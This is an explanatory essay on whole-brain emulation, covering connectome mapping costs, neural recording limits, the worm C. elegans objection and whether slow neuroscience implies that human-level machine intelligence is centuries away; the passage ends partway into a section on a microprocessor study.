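# Whole-brain emulation, the unexplained parts of consciousness, and the distance to human-level machine intelligence

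## Three separate questions and the claim that the answers are centuries away

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a mind. Researchers would scan one brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and their connections, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Popular writers call this mind uploading. Nobody has yet managed it, even for a worm. Estimates of how long it will take to emulate a human brain range from a few decades to thousands of years, and people often treat them as a guide to how long it will be before machines can do what human minds do.

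In a 2015 New York Times article, Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued against the hope, common among transhumanists, that people will soon escape death by moving their minds onto computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had named 2045 as the date. Uploading would need a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Miller wrote that nobody had a realistic estimate of how long a brain-size connectome would take, but his own "wild guess", reprinted in BioEdge's *Mind the gap*, was "centuries". He thought uploading itself was further off. He expected a very long wait before anyone could preserve a brain well enough for some later civilisation, "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now", to recreate the person.

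The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, a reply to Miller's essay, quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why brain emulation could not happen in the very far future. His doubts were about detail. A connectome might give the average strength of each connection, but the actual strength varies over time. Cells keep adapting as the brain learns, and chemicals from the brainstem and hormones from the body change how the whole system behaves. The Foundation answered that future models could include all of this if it mattered, and that some of it might not. It argued that brains are noisy and redundant, so they probably do not depend on the state of individual molecules. It compared the task to a Moon shot and expected it to take decades of heavy spending.

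Neither side based its number on a calculation. Miller calls his a guess, and he gives it right after saying that no realistic estimate exists, which counts against a forecast of centuries as much as against 2045. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a 2014 book of essays on where neuroscience was heading and concluded, among other things, that "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology".

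Other scholars have made claims that sound like Miller's but are not all about the same thing. Rahnev, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes in *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* that he would be shocked to see uploading work within 100 years but that it might happen in 200. The linguist Noam Chomsky was talking about theory when he asked, in an interview for Singularity Weblog's *Noam Chomsky: The Singularity Is Science Fiction*, whether anyone could design "a theory of being smart" and answered, "We're eons away from doing that." Neuroscientists do have a long way to go toward such a theory. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review for 2026, quoted in The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026), they have the necessary understanding of neural circuits for "only a few areas of the brain".

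### The argument about machines

From remarks like these, people draw a conclusion about artificial intelligence. The usual argument has three steps:

1. To build human-level machine intelligence, people must either copy a human brain or understand how it thinks.
2. Both are centuries away.
3. So human-level machine intelligence is centuries away too.

Miller's essay is about uploading, so it bears only on the second step. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, did draw a conclusion about machines in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, which he wrote with his colleague Mark Greaves, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Allen denied that human-level AI would arrive by 2045, which is a more modest claim than that it is centuries away.

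According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from something equivalent to a brain built from scratch. Allen thought such an understanding unlikely by 2045 because science advances irregularly and the brain looks more complicated at each new level of understanding. He thought duplication unlikely because even a good scan is useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.

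The three-step argument does not cover the third route, and slow progress in neuroscience cannot rule it out. Allen needed a separate claim to rule it out, that AI research was far from succeeding this way and was unlikely to speed up. AI Impacts found too little support in the article to evaluate either this claim or his similar claim about neuroscience. Allen's evidence was the state of the field in 2011, so anyone who repeats his conclusion now also has to check the claim about AI research against current systems.

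The two premises can therefore fail separately. If engineers can reach human-level ability without first understanding the brain, the first premise is false, and even a 300-year wait for brain science has no bearing on when machines reach that level. If they do need to understand the brain first, a rapid advance in scanning or theory would still falsify the second premise and bring the date forward. Neither failure would prove that capable machines are near, because they might be far off for reasons that have nothing to do with brains.

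The second premise also treats copying a brain and understanding one as a single task, and people often use "understanding" to include explaining consciousness. Copying a brain, explaining consciousness and building machines that match human abilities are different goals, and when each could happen is a separate question. When someone could copy a human brain depends on microscopes, recordings and computers. When science could explain consciousness depends on experiments and on a philosophical dispute about what an explanation would have to achieve. The direct evidence for when machines could match human abilities is what machines can do.

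### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Most neurons in a human brain signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell's output fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. When a spike reaches a synapse, the first neuron usually releases a chemical that makes the second more or less likely to spike. Synapses strengthen and weaken with activity, which neuroscientists call plasticity and regard as a basis of learning. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, spread more widely and change how whole circuits respond.

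Not every nervous system relies on spikes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that only a few neurons in the worm *C. elegans* seem to spike. Its motor neurons appear to use graded signals, which rise and fall smoothly.

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. A fruit fly has about 140,000. A mouse has about 70 million and a human about 86 billion, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. A human brain therefore has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and about 285 million times as many as the worm's entire nervous system. It also has more than 100 trillion connections, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should)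 consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* But neuron count alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times the human number.

### Emulation, simulation and reverse engineering

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations in software. They separate it from simulation with a little mathematics. Let a system have an internal state *x* that changes according to a rule *f* as inputs *I* arrive, and let a second rule *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

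x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, in which case the outputs match because the inner workings do.

No brain could pass this test if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the original and the copy diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might equally well have done.

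Whole-brain emulation means a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily working the same way inside. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

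A digital twin brain is a model of one living person's brain that is updated with new measurements of that person. An emulation doesn't have to be updated this way, and scanning a brain at the level of synapses destroys it, so no further measurements are possible.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. They define a "minimal brain emulation" by requirements on seven scales, which run from pure simulation to full emulation.

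| Scale | Pure simulation | Between the two | Full emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Statistical rules, some from partial maps | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Coverage | A small circuit | One or more brain areas, up to about the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Basic types, then some subclasses | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
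| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes, then more extensive learning rules | Full, with connections growing and disappearing |
| Neuron model | None given | Firing-rate units, then single-point neurons that spike | Neurons with several compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator, then several | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Slower than spikes, then on the scale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

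A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. To determine whether it is faithful, researchers have to compare its predictions with the living animal. The Asimov Press essay gives a plainer list of four requirements for a viable emulation, and no existing model meets all of them. They are a wiring diagram; some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, such as hormones; accurate neural activity that follows from these; and wiring that changes with activity.

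Reverse engineering the mind means working out the principles by which a brain produces thought, well enough to build something that works on them, without copying any one brain. Chomsky had this in mind, and it takes more than predicting how brains respond. Some AI models can now make such predictions, but The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided on whether these models will help them understand how brains work.

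### Consciousness and human-level ability

A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of brain events jointly sufficient for a given conscious experience, such as seeing red. The hard problem is to explain why brain processes are accompanied by experience at all, as distinct from how they control behaviour. Alan Jasanoff, an MIT researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, thinks that even a map of every neuron and its interactions would not easily explain why people feel things as they do.

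A working copy of a brain would not settle the question of consciousness either. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, told the Institute that emulation may become possible if consciousness depends mainly on the brain's functional organisation, but that it is still unclear how much detail an emulation would need. Her colleague Caitlin Lienkaemper said that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify trusting a measurement of it, especially in a machine.

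Human-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every or nearly every task at least as well as human workers, though the wording varies between surveys of experts. The definition concerns performance, so a machine could meet it even if it had no experiences and no one could explain how it worked.

### Copying without understanding, and ability without a brain

Computer emulators show that people can copy a system without understanding everything it does. A programmer who wants to run old software on a new machine reproduces the old processor, its memory and its inputs and outputs. The old programs then run, even if the programmer doesn't know what some of them are for. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to brains. A brain emulator would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules for how they change from moment to moment, but not an explanation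 of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. They think people could know all the parts and interactions and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

The weak point is the local rules, because nobody has written down how neurons behave the way a computer's designers wrote down how its processor behaves. Allen's objection to duplication applies here, and evidence from the worm supports it so far. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades and have still failed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, who works on the problem at MIT, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. Copying a brain may not require a theory of thought, but it does require a good deal of knowledge about cells and synapses, and researchers disagree on how much is enough.

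The Asimov Press essay uses aeroplanes to illustrate ability without a brain-like design, since they fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of a bird's feathers and muscles. Its example from AI is large language models, which can finish a sentence as a person would but have a different architecture from the brain's. These models do bear some likeness to the brain, because they are artificial neural networks built from much simplified versions of neurons. However, typical networks of this kind are at the pure-simulation end of the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use for cell types and time. Finishing sentences is a small part of what people do with their minds, so the example cannot establish that machines will match the rest, but it does show that the first premise needs its own argument.

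## What maps of brain wiring show

Zanichelli and colleagues think that wiring maps (connectomes) of ever larger brains are becoming feasible, but that recording every cell in those brains will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. If copying a brain is less than centuries away, the first signs should therefore appear in wiring maps. So far researchers have complete maps for a few small animals, but not for any mammal.

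### How researchers make a connectome

To map the wiring of a dead animal's brain, researchers fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, take it out and cut it up. In a fruit fly, the finest branches of a neuron are less than 200 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, so nearly all connectomes so far come from electron microscopes.

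Two teams that published fly maps in 2026 cut their specimens in different ways. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which mapped a female fly, one team collected 7,010 sections, each about 45 nanometres thick, on a film-coated tape and imaged them one by one. The other team cut a male fly's nervous system into 66 pieces, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A microscope scanned the surface of a piece, the team shaved off a very thin layer, and the microscope scanned the new surface. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the male fly paper, reports that seven microscopes did this for 13 months and produced 160 trillion image points, each 8 nanometres across, from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue.

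Software then puts the images back together. A little tissue was missing where the male fly's pieces met, and Michał Januszewski of Google Research explained in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his team used a generative AI model to smooth over the seams. Software next traces each cell. One of Google's tools, the flood-filling network, starts from a single point inside a cell and finds all the other points in it. Other networks detect synapses. In the male fly, about 82% of the synapses that the software marked were real, and it found about 81% of those that existed.

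The last step is for people to check the software's tracing. The software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces, or joins two neurons into one and so gives each the other's connections. Proofreaders scroll through the images and correct both kinds of mistake. Proofreading the male fly map took an estimated 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. The female fly map took 38.6 person-years, spread across 155 proofreaders over about three and a half years. A mouse neuron is much bigger, with many more branches, and Asimov Press estimates that proofreading one takes 40 hours or more. At that rate, the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years, so a mouse map is feasible only if machines do most of the checking.

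### The record so far

Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly study, was a graduate student in 1971 at the British laboratory that made the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*. He told International Business Times that his colleagues had bought a giant computer and planned to trace the neurons with machine vision. After about two years, they realized the computer was far too weak. They instead printed the images on photographic paper and traced each neuron with coloured markers. The laboratory published the map in 1986.

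For decades no one finished a larger map. Researchers then mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva in 2023 and an adult female fly in 2024, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The female map came from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and experienced proofreaders had been correcting AI tracings since 2019. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, maps the male fly's whole central nervous system, including the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord.

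| Year | Tissue | Neurons | Connections | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 electrical junctions, in an updated version | Complete |
| 2020 | Female fly, half the brain | About 25,000 | 21 million | People verified it |
| 2023 | Fly larva, whole brain | About 3,000 | Not compared here | Complete |
| 2024 | Female fly, whole brain | 139,255 | More than 50 million | Proofread |
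| 2024 | Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 16,000 identified | Not compared here | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| 2025 | Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million, detected by software | A small fraction of neurons |
| 2026 | Male fly, brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 | About 125 million with both ends traced | Proofread |

Sources give different numbers of connections for the last row. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million, while Google's announcement, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), gives 125 million. The larger number counts all the connections the software detected, and the smaller one counts those a researcher can follow from one known neuron to another. According to the preprint, the software found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, because one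 sending site at a fly synapse usually faces several receiving sites. For 40.1% of the 312 million connections, or about 125 million, people have proofread the neurons on both sides.

"Complete" therefore means less than it seems to. Berg and colleagues are confident that they have essentially every neuron traceable in the images, and they checked every fragment with more than 100 connections. But most of the detected connections have at least one end on a fragment not yet attached to a proofread neuron. In the female brain-and-cord map, researchers have identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of synapses. These gaps may not matter much for studying the main routes through a fly's nervous system, because the maps include the large branches. Anyone building an emulation would have to fill the gaps or show that it works without the missing connections.

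The two mammal samples are at an earlier stage. The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project, which recorded activity in the tissue before mapping it. Its detected connections outnumber the traced connections in the male fly map by more than four to one, but the sample is only 0.2% of a mouse brain, and proofreaders have checked only a small part of it. The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain. Mouse projects under way aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. The next whole-brain map will probably be of a larval zebrafish, since Januszewski and Jain expect a fully proofread one soon.

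### What could make a map cheaper

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. Mammals still cost more than zebrafish. Their co-author Maximilian Schons writes in an essay for Asimov Press that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents.

He also reports a 2023 estimate for a whole mouse brain from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. Proofreading, which means correcting the software's mistakes, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95% of the total. The whole project would take up to 17 years. Spread over 70 million neurons, the proofreading comes to $100 to $300 each, well below the $1,000 that Schons gives for rodents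 today.

Three techniques could bring these figures down. One is expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015. Researchers soak the brain in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies and let it swell, now by up to twenty times. This makes synapses large enough to see with light microscopes. Fluorescent dyes can also show which proteins are present, which the grey images from an electron microscope mostly can't.

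E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. It adds genetic material to the tissue so that each neuron makes its own random-looking mix of proteins, and antibodies then stain these mixes in different colours. When a branch disappears and another turns up a little further on, software can compare their colours to check whether they belong to the same cell.

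PATHFINDER, a system from Google Research, traces neurons by joining fragments. Google trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had verified, to learn how real neurons branch and curve. When the system proposes to join two fragments, the network scores how plausible the result looks and rejects unlikely joins. Schons writes that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Google has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate by adding synthetic neurons to the training data.

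Based on these three, Schons estimates that a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million. The estimate assumes that proofreading will be "basically automated", and much of the saving depends on it. An 80-fold cut in Wellcome's proofreading bill leaves about $90 million to $260 million, excluding the cost of microscopes. The same cut applied to the $1,000 price leaves $12.50 per neuron, or $875 million for the mouse. A total budget of $100 million allows about $1.40 per neuron. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and only later ones in the tens of millions.

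The imaging is unproven at this scale too. Researchers have used expansion microscopy to reconstruct mouse cortex densely, and to image entire mouse brains quickly but at lower resolution. Barcoding is at the proof-of-concept stage. Zanichelli and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that the latest tracing software brings proofreading costs down to about the level of imaging costs and makes cubic-millimetre volumes of mammalian brain affordable. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times that size. Wellcome's figure looks out of date, but Schons's is a price for a production line that no one has yet run from end to end. A test is coming fairly soon. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

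Storage is a smaller but still non-trivial obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction would fill about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes). Wellcome had allowed for half that. Images of a human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two thousand times as much. AI-based compression has shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128. If it worked as well on images of a human brain, they would fill roughly 16 to 22 exabytes.

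### Two calculations for a human brain

The calculations below are illustrative arithmetic done here on the figures above. They are not published forecasts.

The first is about money. At today's price of $100 a neuron, a connectome of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1,000 a neuron, the cost of proofreading in rodents, it would cost $86 trillion. No one will pay either sum, so a human map will require much lower prices. Schons estimates that an affordable project, at around a billion dollars, would need a price of one cent per neuron, ten thousand times less than today's. If mapping a mouse brain costs as little as he hopes, his simple extrapolation gives about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one.

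The largest complete wiring map had 302 neurons in 1986 and 166,700 in 2026. That is about 9.1 doublings in 40 years, or one every 4.4 years. Reaching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 19 more doublings. At the same pace, that would take 83 years, and a human connectome would be complete around 2109.

But suppose the count starts in 2020, with the 25,000 neurons of the partial fly brain. The number then doubles every 2.2 years, and the human map arrives around 2068. Other starting points give stranger answers:

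| Starting map | Doubling time | Human connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 4.4 years | About 2109 |
| Half a fly brain, 2020 | 2.2 years | About 2068 |
| Fly larva, 2023 | 0.5 years | About 2036 |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 7.7 years | About 2172 |

All four rows end at the same map, the male fly's, but their results differ by 136 years. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that growth follows the line. The points also aren't comparable, because one is a whole nervous system and another is half a brain. Each species' nervous system has a roughly fixed size, so the record stays the same for years and then jumps when a team finishes the next species. A trend in neuron counts is also a poor guide to the trend in effort, because a fly neuron took half an hour to proofread and a mouse neuron takes 80 times as long.

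Mapping the mouse brain would be a better test than any of these trend lines. The worm line puts a mouse-sized map at about 2064, and the 2020 line puts it at about 2045. Both dates would be far too late if the mouse were finished in the 2030s, but they could be too early if proofreading doesn't become automatic. Such arithmetic can't rule out Kenneth Miller's guess that a brain-size connectome will take centuries, but progress since 2020 doesn't support it either. The main obstacle is the cost of repeating known steps many more times, and such costs have already fallen by a factor of more than 100 since the worm was mapped.

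### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain, as work on the worm *C. elegans* has shown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that researchers still lack the electrical measurements to confirm which of the worm's chemical synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. Modellers commonly assume that 26 of its neurons are inhibitory because they release the transmitter GABA.

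For flies, software can predict a synapse's transmitter from its appearance. The female brain-and-cord team did this for eight transmitters, and its results largely agree with earlier predictions. The receiving side is harder because a transmitter's effect depends on the receptors it meets, and electron microscopy gives little information about receptor types or about the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues list both among the things a modeller needs to set the strength of a synapse and the excitability of a cell.

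Without measured connection strengths, researchers use synapse counts instead. The female brain-and-cord study estimated how much one neuron influences another from the share of the second neuron's incoming synapses that come from the first, and followed these shares through the network. It found that a fly's muscles and glands respond mostly to sensors in the same part of the body, through local loops, and that brain regions for learning and navigation supervise these loops. The wiring map made these findings possible, but the measure doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the paper warns that the scores "are no substitute for experiments".

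Some brain signals don't follow the wiring. Brains use hundreds of neuromodulators, including small proteins called neuropeptides, and a connectome doesn't show when or where cells release them. It also leaves out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, although they appear in the images. No one knows how much of their activity an emulation would have to include.

A map also shows one animal at one moment. Fly researchers have only recently gone beyond a single individual, according to the review *Connectomes*. Berg and colleagues compared their map of a male with earlier maps of females, and matched 96.4% of the neurons in his brain to a cell type in at least one of the females. The wiring plan is evidently much the same from one fly to the next, which helps in studying how fly brains work. But a copy of a particular person would have to reproduce whatever makes that person's brain unlike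 other people's, including the changes that learning has left in its synapses.

Expansion microscopy could recover some of the missing chemistry, since researchers can stain the same tissue for receptors and other proteins. The added cost depends on how many proteins matter. Schons says an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, in which case his mouse estimate would cover only part of the data. To find out which labels matter, researchers have to compare maps with recordings from living brains. They also need to learn whether wiring can predict activity at all.

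## What recordings of living brains show

A wiring map comes from a dead brain, so researchers have to record neurons in a living animal to find out what they do with their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation needs these recordings both to set values missing from the map and to test the finished model on activity its builders didn't use to tune it.

Hospital scanners can cover a whole human brain, but they can't detect single neurons or spikes. Detecting those requires invasive methods, each of which has trade-offs.

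### Three ways to record single neurons

Electrodes record a neuron's electrical signals directly and can time a spike to the millisecond. Patch-clamp recording, the most precise kind, works on only one or a few cells at a time. Chips with many electrodes usually record up to about 1,000 neurons, and the best reach several thousand. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons compares these chips to microphones dangling over a conference room. It is hard to tell which neuron made which signal, and every needle damages the tissue it passes through.

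Calcium imaging records neurons with light instead of electrodes. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rises, and film them through a microscope. This captures far more cells than electrodes do, but it often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second and misses individual spikes in many types of neuron.

Voltage imaging replaces the calcium sensor with a protein that responds to the neuron's voltage fast enough to follow spikes. The method is newer, and so far the recordings are short.

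| Method | Most neurons at once | Speed | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch clamp | One or a few | Milliseconds | Coverage |
| Electrode arrays | Several thousand | Milliseconds | Coverage; needles damage tissue |
| Calcium imaging | About a million, in mouse cortex | Often 1 to 30 images a second | Individual spikes in many neurons |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands, in larval zebrafish | Close to the speed of spikes | Duration |

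No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, recordings of a million neurons in the cortex cover a little over 1% of the brain. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes.

Recordings are also short, lasting at most a hundredth of the animal's life in every species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover. The animal's head usually has to stay fixed in place. Chemical signals are even harder to track, since researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the neuromodulators.

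### Why a mammal's brain is harder

According to Schons, electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. Optical methods now sample a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons calls this a 1,000-fold gain, but by his own figures it is 20,000-fold. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse, 700 times today's rate, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times today's rate.

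If the recording rate kept growing as it has since the 1980s, it would be high enough to record a whole mouse brain in about 26 years and a whole human brain in about 55. This extrapolation is only illustrative, and there is good reason to distrust it. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can image only a patch a few millimetres wide, and most of a mammal's neurons lie too deep. Electrodes can go deeper, but at 1,000 neurons per chip a mouse would need 70,000 chips, and that many needles would destroy its brain.

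Mapping doesn't have this problem. A team can slice a dead brain as thinly as it likes and take years over the imaging.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how structure determines activity. Researchers would then apply the results to a mammal's wiring map and check the predictions against sparse recordings. The plan works only if structure predicts activity well, and the worm is the obvious animal in which to test this.

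### The worm objection

Critics of brain emulation often point out that researchers mapped the wiring of the worm C. elegans 40 years ago, and there is still no convincing emulation of it. They argue that if the worm's 302 neurons have proved too difficult to emulate, emulating the 86 billion in a human brain looks hopeless.

Schons answers that a small nervous system isn't necessarily easy to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can track. He says the best recordings capture about half the neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it moves. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that did better, following about 150 head neurons in freely moving worms, but its sessions lasted only 16 minutes.

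The 1986 map was also less complete than the objection implies. Its makers pieced it together from five animals, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the map left a major gap in the wiring of the ventral cord. Modellers lacked measurements of most of the worm's ion channels and used values from other species instead. Nobody could switch the worm's neurons on with light until 2005. On this view, an emulation is possible in principle, but the data it needs are missing.

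Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) collected some of that data in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried a calcium sensor, coloured labels that help identify the cell, and a protein that activates the cell when light hits it. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a brief pulse of light and watched how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

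Only 6% of the pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response, and a large share of the directly connected pairs showed no response. Signals can also take indirect routes, so the team simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring map and used gene activity to estimate its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the others, but overall its predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair (R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was below zero). The fit remained poor even when the team chose the strengths and signs that best matched the measurements.

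Some of the mismatch came from neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells instead of crossing a synapse. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way, at about the same speed as other pairs.

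These results confirm that the worm's wiring map is not enough by itself, but they also support Schons's reply. The measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the synapse counts or the simulation did, so better data improved the predictions.

The experiment has limits. The added genes slowed the worms from an average of 0.15 millimetres a second to 0.02, and the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next. Some of the simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting peptides may work better in a tiny worm than in a large brain, where they have further to travel.

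For most of the 40 years since 1986, nobody could make the measurements that emulation needs, so the lack of success in that time is only weak evidence that emulation is centuries away. But we won't know whether missing data fully explains the lack of success until someone collects the data and builds a working emulation of the worm.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Data can be ambiguous too, because circuits with different settings can produce the same activity. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this for a small lobster circuit that generates a rhythm in three phases, with different neurons firing in turn. They modelled it with three neurons and seven synapses. Four synapses could each have five strengths, and three could have six, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. Two of the neurons came in five versions and the third in six. The number of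 possible circuits was therefore:

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

They simulated every one. About 4 million produced the three phases in the right order. Of these, 452,516, or 2.2% of all the circuits simulated, also fell within the range of real lobsters on 15 measures, such as how long each burst of firing lasted. The successful circuits had very different settings. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh nearly always had to be weak.

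This result comes from models, and real lobsters may vary less. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that a lobster's circuit also has to keep working when neuromodulators change its cells, which might rule out many of the solutions. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to re-examine the claim that real circuits have such different settings.

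This ambiguity could make emulation easier, because if many settings produce the same behaviour, a modeller may not have to get every synapse exactly right. But a model can match every recording and still go wrong in a situation that nobody recorded. One remedy is to disturb the circuit. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that two circuits that look identical at rest can respond differently to an injected current, which reveals differences in their connections.

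A wiring map can also narrow the possibilities. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this on artificial networks, two of them based on fly connectomes. A "teacher" network stood in for a brain. A "student" network had the same wiring but not the same neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and checked whether it could predict the activity of the rest.

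Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance when the wiring was known, but the predictions failed without it. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If the activity of a million neurons is a combination of ten basic patterns, recording a well-chosen few of them can be enough to work out what the rest are doing.

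If this holds for real brains, researchers may never need to record all 86 billion human neurons, and the physical limits on recording would matter much less. But it is far from certain that it does. The student had the right wiring, while Randi and colleagues found that a real worm's wiring doesn't account for all the signals that matter. Accuracy well above chance may also fall far short of what a faithful copy needs. And nobody knows how many patterns it would take to describe everything a human brain does, rather than just what a fly's brain does while tracking its heading.

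### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

Reverse engineering a brain is a different task from copying one, and more data may not be enough to do it.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. Versions of it ran the Apple I and early Atari games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation that could run the original games. The simulation let Jonas and Kording record every part of the chip at once, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

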